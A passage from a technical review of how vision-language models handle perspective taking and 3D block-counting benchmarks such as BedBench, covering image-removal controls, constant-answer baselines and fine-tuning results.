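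The same researchers also ran a test with real obstacles, called the Director Task. The model sees a grid of shelves from the front, while a "director" stands behind and asks for an object. Some cells have opaque backs, so the director can't see what is in them. If the director asks for the topmost star, the model has to ignore any star the director can't see. On items that described the object by its position, o3 was right 97% of the time when no hidden object fitted the description and 37% when one did. For o4-mini the figures were 66% and 17%.

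The task requires hardly any geometry, because a dark background marks the closed cells and the instructions explain what it means. The models also showed the same pattern when they received the grid as text. Their main difficulty therefore seems to be using the information about what the director can see, rather than working out lines of sight from a picture.

Prunty and colleagues also found signs of a shortcut on Level 2 questions, which ask how a symbol looks to the person. When the person faced nearly the same way as the viewer, o4-mini was right 45% of the time. Accuracy fell to about 30% when the person stood sideways, then rose to 57% when they faced almost the opposite way. Mentally turning the scene should get harder as the angle grows, as it does for people. A simple rule, such as swapping left and right or turning a 6 into a 9, works when the person is exactly opposite but not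 at angles in between. In the Director Task, the researchers had the director sometimes say "from your point of view" and sometimes "from my point of view", so that always swapping left and right would fail.

*Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested 24 models on the separate steps of a Level 2 task and on the full task, using strings of characters that look different from another side. The models correctly recognised that another viewer would see something different 90.4% of the time, but were near chance at rotating the string (26.1%). On the full task they scored 10.3%, far enough below chance to suggest a systematic error, probably giving the string as it looks from the camera.

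Models from mid-2026 still have this problem. *LeRF* (Xiao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5 on questions about where things are. The models scored 80% to 84% when the questions took the camera's viewpoint, but 43% to 56% when they took the viewpoint of a person or object in the picture. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may do better.

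*Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) tested eight VLMs, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.0 Flash, on items much closer to the control that VPT-Strategy lacks. In some of the pictures, the flat layout suggests one spatial relation but the 3D scene has another. For each of these, the paper recorded whether the model followed the 3D relation, followed the flat layout or declined to choose. Scoring answers to line-of-sight images this way would show whether a model uses the crossing rule or the real geometry.

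Two groups trained models on perspective taking and then changed something. Xiao and colleagues taught a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters to draw three arrows on a person or object, showing its front, left and up directions, and to use the drawing to answer. The model's score on questions from the viewpoint of a person or object rose from 47% to 54%, and its score from imagined viewpoints rose from 45% to 56%. When the researchers turned the arrows by 90 degrees to test whether the model used them, overall accuracy dropped from 58.0% to 54.1%. The model does use the arrows, but it must get most of its answers in some other way, because a model that followed them closely should have done far worse when the "front" arrow pointed in the wrong direction.

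Leonard and Murray (2026) came closest to repeating Linsley and colleagues' method, in *Cognitively-Inspired Tokens Overcome Egocentric Bias in Multimodal Models*. They trained LLaVA, an older open VLM, to describe a person's pose with special tokens before judging left and right from that person's point of view. On their own test, accuracy stayed high, at 95%, for people facing the same way as the viewer, and rose from 0% to 100% for people facing the opposite way. The scores change in steps of ten points, so each is probably based on about ten images.

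They then tested the trained model on other pictures. With Góral and colleagues' toy figures, accuracy for the opposed viewpoints rose from 27% to 66%, and with photographs it rose from 14% to 84%. But on photographs of people facing the same way as the viewer, where left and right should stay as they are, accuracy fell from 83% to 58%. This control suggests that the model had, at least in part, learned to swap left and right too readily, though it includes only about a dozen images. All these tests are about left and right, and none has an object blocking the view, so they don't show whether a model trained today would pass VPT-Strategy.

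## Block objects and scores obtained without the image

In the 3D-PC, fine-tuned networks lost much of their accuracy when the objects moved in a new way. BedBench, a benchmark from October 2026, instead kept the objects the same and changed the question. It also removed the images to test which scores a model could get without them.

BedBench has thirteen tasks, most of them about objects built from 10 to 15 unit blocks. The researchers tested 16 VLMs. Twelve have downloadable weights: six sizes of Qwen3.5, four of Gemma 4, GLM-4.6V-Flash and Kimi-VL. The other four are GPT-5, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Thirty volunteers each answered one question per task, so each human score comes from only 30 answers.

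### Checking for ambiguous objects

A program builds each object block by block. Every new block must touch the object and rest on the ground or on another block. The program then renders the object from two opposite sides, viewed from above.

Two views can still hide a block or fit more than one object, so the program generates 500 other random objects and renders them from the same two viewpoints. If one of them has nearly the same outlines (an IoU of at least 0.995 in both views) but a different top, front or side view, the program discards the original object. It also removes each block in turn, and discards the object if any removal leaves both outlines practically unchanged.

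Random objects rarely resemble each other that closely, so the comparison with 500 of them is a fairly weak check. After the experiments, the researchers ran a stricter check in which they recoloured, removed or added single blocks and compared the full pictures. Only one of the 100 test objects had a block that was almost entirely hidden in both views, and leaving that object out changed no model's accuracy by more than one point.

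### Scores against a constant answer

Averaged over the thirteen tasks, people scored 70.0% and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 51.5%. A program that always gave the commonest answer to each task would score 36.7%. The tasks differ a great deal:

| Task | Humans | Best model | Commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the blocks of every colour | 93% | 7% | 1% |
| Name the commonest colour or colours | 77% | 37% | 9% |
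| Count all the blocks | 77% | 40% | 34% |
| Count the floors | 70% | 77% | 43% |
| Is any column more than three blocks high? | 63% | 90% | 77% |
| Does the object fit in a given container? | 73% | 92% | 50% |
| Is the silhouette symmetric? | 53% | 61% | 58% |

People scored lower on the column question than a program that always says no, so the models' win on it is less clear than it looks. A model can also answer the question without separating the object into columns, by judging the height of the whole object. Every block rests on the ground or on another block, so the tallest column always has as many blocks as the object has floors.

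Accuracy can also make models look worse than they are. With reasoning switched on, the twelve open models averaged 72.9% on the column question, below the 77% that always answering no would score. But their balanced accuracy was 73.3%, well above the 50% that any constant answer gets, so they did get useful information from the pictures.

### Whether a silhouette is symmetric

In the symmetry task, a model sees the two pictures and has to say whether the object's silhouette is symmetric. The answer is yes if the silhouette seen straight from the top, the front or the side stays the same when flipped left to right or top to bottom. The model never sees these three views. A model using geometry would work out where the blocks are, project them in the three directions and compare the halves of each projection. Flipping the picture itself doesn't give the answer, unlike with the random grids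 in "Detecting symmetry in flat patterns".

People got 16 out of 30 of these questions right (53.3%). The best model result was 61.0%, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash got 60%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 51%. Always answering no would score 58%. The difference between 61% and 58% could easily be due to chance, because there were only 100 questions and 61% was the highest of 28 results. The open models' average balanced accuracy was 51.0% without reasoning and 50.4% with it, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

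The researchers removed the images and repeated the task with three models. Qwen3.5-27B scored 57%, Gemma 4 31B scored 56%, and GLM-4.6V-Flash scored 58%, both with and without the images. Without images, all three answered no at least 98% of the time. GLM's detailed scores show that it also answered no for every object when it had the images.

These results are weak evidence that models can't perceive symmetry, because the instructions don't match the answers. The basic prompt doesn't specify which silhouette counts. Reasoning models got a longer prompt with instructions to check the outlines in the two pictures, but the correct answers come from the top, front and side views. For example, three blocks lying in an L on the floor count as symmetric because they look like a plain bar from the side, but their outline in a slanted view usually isn't symmetric. People got the same instructions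 as the models, which may be why they did no better than chance. The task also doesn't test for mirror symmetry in 3D, since an asymmetric object can have a symmetric front view.

### Removing the image

The same three models did the other tasks without images as well. Each cell gives accuracy with the images, then without them, when the models answered without reasoning:

| Task | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma 4 31B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
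|---|---|---|---|
| Do any touching blocks share a colour? | 55%, 51% | 61%, 51% | 53%, 51% |
| Count the floors | 72%, 43% | 61%, 43% | 61%, 43% |
| Is any column more than three blocks high? | 90%, 77% | 83%, 23% | 78%, 23% |
| Count all the blocks | 40%, 0% | 35%, 0% | 22%, 34% |
| Count all the blocks, five options | 92%, 56% | 78%, 100% | 80%, 87% |

Without the images, most of the models' scores come from giving the same answer for every object. All three models answered "three" for the number of floors every time, which was right for 43% of the objects. GLM answered "ten" for the number of blocks every time, and scored higher than it did with the images.

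The drop in a model's score without the image is a poor measure of how much the model uses the image. On the column question, Qwen lost 13 points and Gemma lost 60, mostly because Qwen's constant answer was "no" and Gemma's was "yes". It is better to compare a model's score with the image to the score of the best constant answer, which is the same for every model.

Gemma's 100% without images comes from a multiple-choice version of the block-counting task, which the researchers built to show how much an answer format can raise scores. It listed five possible totals in order of size and always put the correct one third. Without images, Gemma chose the third option every time. With images it scored 78%, apparently because the pictures sometimes led it to choose another option. Across the twelve open models, this format raised accuracy by an average of 39 points over open-ended counting, without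 giving them any more information about the objects. BedBench's ordinary multiple-choice tasks shuffle the options, so always choosing the same position scores at most 37% with three options and 51% with two.

### Training on the test questions

Testing a model without the image reveals only the shortcuts that the model already uses. A model trained on similar questions might learn others. Brown and colleagues, who found the bias towards books in CV-Bench, therefore recommend that before releasing a test, designers train a model on it.

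A text-only model trains on four fifths of the test questions and their answers, then answers the remaining fifth without images. Over five rounds, each with a different fifth held out, it answers every question, but never one it trained on. If it does much better than it did before training, the questions must contain patterns that give away answers.

In their experiments, training raised Qwen2-7B's score from 24.7 to 42.7 on VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about videos, and from 47.3 to 60.3 on CV-Bench. The model could learn, for example, that more than half of the counting answers in VSI-Bench are "2". Training made almost no difference on MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge, but GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images, probably from prior knowledge.

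Before training, Qwen2-7B scored 25.5 without the image on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and 24.2 on MMStar, whose designers had chosen questions that need the image. Both scores are close to guessing, so judging by these scores alone, the two tests would have looked equally hard to answer without the image. After training, the scores rose by 13.6 points on VSI-Bench and 5.4 on MMStar.

Brown and colleagues also tried to repair VSI-Bench by removing the 54% of questions that were easiest to guess from answer statistics. A video model trained on similar questions then scored 32.0 without the videos, down from 44.7, and 48.7 with them, down from 57.1. The difference between the two scores grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4.

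Nobody seems to have trained a text-only model on BedBench in this way. In most of its tasks the wording never changes, so such a model could learn little beyond the most common answer. The container task differs because the question gives the container's dimensions, and a large container is more likely to hold the object. Qwen3.5-27B scored 57% on this task without images, while always giving the same answer would score 50%. The difference could be luck, but training a text-only model on the questions would show how accurate a model can be from the container's size alone.

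### What a missing image can and can't show

Models' scores without images vary widely between tests. *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that four frontier models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six widely used benchmarks, with medical benchmarks at the upper end. For *OVO-S-Bench* (2026), researchers gave GPT-5.4 only the text of questions from 12 other spatial benchmarks. Its scores ranged from 42 points above chance to 2 points below.

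Results are harder to interpret when only part of an image is removed. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), researchers deleted a random 75% of the image tokens before two small VLMs answered questions about whether an object was present. Accuracy fell by only about 3%. But the remaining quarter of the tokens may be enough to detect a dog, especially since each token can already contain information from the rest of the image.

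Even when removing the whole image changes nothing, the model may still have been using it. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Credit Audit for Multimodal Spatial Reasoning*, measured how strongly a model favours its chosen answer over the alternative, both with the image and without it. They call this the support *r* for the answer, and calculate

gap = *r*(image) − the larger of *r*(text only) and *r*(blank image).

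If the gap is zero or less, the image adds no support for the answer beyond what the question alone provides. For four open models on two sets of yes-or-no questions about spatial relations, 13% to 26% of all answers were correct but had a gap of zero or less.

Liu and colleagues tested answers of this kind by reversing the relation in controlled pictures, for example by putting the object on the other side. The reversal changed the models' support for their answers in 82% to 100% of cases and changed the answer in 32%. The models were therefore responding to the picture, although removing it had made no difference because the question already suggested the same answer. The reversed picture is the control item, since a blank one only shows what the model does without a picture.

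### Counting the blocks of each colour

In BedBench's colour-counting task, a model has to give the number of blocks of every colour in an object. A single wrong count makes the whole answer wrong, so a model would score poorly by giving the same answer for every object. People scored 93.3%, and the best model, Gemma 4 31B with reasoning, scored 7.2%.

Strict scoring isn't the main reason for the low scores. When the open models answered without reasoning, they gave the right number of blocks for only 32.5% of the colours present. Always answering "one block" would be right for 61.5% of those colours. The models counted too many blocks far more often than too few, perhaps because they counted the same block once in each picture, although the researchers didn't test this.

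As a control, the researchers drew the same blocks as separate flat tiles. Qwen3.5-27B got 52.4% of the full answers right for the tiles, compared with 3.0% for the 3D objects. Most of its remaining mistakes came from calling gold tiles yellow. If gold and yellow count as one colour, the scores are 89.8% for tiles and 6.0% for objects. So Qwen can count coloured squares, and its difficulty comes from something about the 3D pictures. The tiles removed the overlaps, the original layout and the need to combine two views all at once, so the control doesn't show which of these matters most.

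The researchers then fine-tuned only the language part of Qwen on 800 new objects from the same generator. Exact answers rose from 3.0% to 68.6%. The unchanged visual features must therefore have contained enough information to count most of the objects, even though the original model rarely used it.

A probe trained on the features that Qwen's visual part passes to its language part gave a similar result. Using the same 800 objects for training, it recovered every count correctly for 65.0% of the test objects. This nonlinear probe learned which parts of the two pictures to combine and passed the result through a small network, so it may have done some of the counting itself. A simpler readout of averaged features got 21.0%. With 200 training objects instead of 800, the first probe got only 28.0%, so a probe may fail just because it had too few training examples.

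Neither result shows that the counting method is geometric. The training and test objects had the same range of sizes, and the two pictures always showed an object from opposite sides. Tests with larger objects or different viewpoints would show whether the fine-tuned model had learned a general way to match blocks across views.

### Using the counts to answer another question

Once a model has the right counts, it has everything it needs for several other tasks. If *n*(*c*) is the number of blocks of colour *c*, then

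- the total number of blocks is the sum of all *n*(*c*),
- the number of colours is the number of *c* with *n*(*c*) above zero, and
- the commonest colours are those with the largest *n*(*c*).

The fine-tuned Qwen named the most common colours correctly from the images 35.0% of the time, up from 18.0% before fine-tuning. However, the counts it had given for the same objects implied the right colours 74.6% of the time. When the researchers removed the images and gave the model its own counts as text, it named the right colours 74.2% of the time. For objects whose counts were all correct, it named the right colours 99.4% of the time from the text and 40.8% from the images.

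Qwen can therefore report the counts when asked and find the largest number in a list, but it doesn't reliably combine the two steps when it has to answer straight from the pictures. Fine-tuning seems to have taught it a way to answer one question, with only a partial benefit for related ones. The same training raised its score by 24 points for the number of colours and by 7 points for touching blocks of the same colour.

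The comparison is a bit harsh because the model had to answer without writing anything down first. A person asked for the most common colour would probably count before answering. Letting the fine-tuned model write out its counts first might remove most of the gap, since that would give it the same numbers as the text did. The researchers don't report that test.

The untuned models' answers were also inconsistent with each other. When the open models answered without reasoning, their choice of most common colours matched their own counts for 21.6% of objects, compared with 2.4% by chance. The four closed models, which did reason, reached 39.0%. Some of this inconsistency could come from a model counting differently each time, but that can't easily explain the totals. The open models' answers for the total number of blocks matched the sum of their colour counts only 4.0% of the time, slightly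 less than chance. The totals were right 31.8% of the time and the sums only 3.8%, so the models evidently don't reach a total by adding up colours. Always answering "ten" would have been right about as often as their totals were.

### Newer models

The closed models tested on BedBench date from August 2025 to March 2026, and none is a Claude model. There seem to be no published BedBench scores for GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Opus 5.5, but researchers have run image-removal tests on some of these models.

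*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 522 visual tasks without the images or videos. The model passed only four on all three attempts and 67 at least once, mostly by luck on questions with two possible answers. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026) tested six recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, with plain grey images in place of pictures of shapes. Five of the six pointed out in at least 99.3% of their replies that the shapes weren't there.

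Newer models can also do much harder spatial tasks. In *SpaceAct* (2026), models solve 3D puzzles such as mazes by acting over many turns. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93.2% of the puzzles, GPT-6 Astra 84.1% and Gemini 4 Argon 65.9%, while choosing valid moves at random solved 6.8%. These scores make it risky to assume that the best models of late 2026 would still get only 7% on BedBench's colour counts, although the puzzles don't test exact counting or agreement between linked answers.
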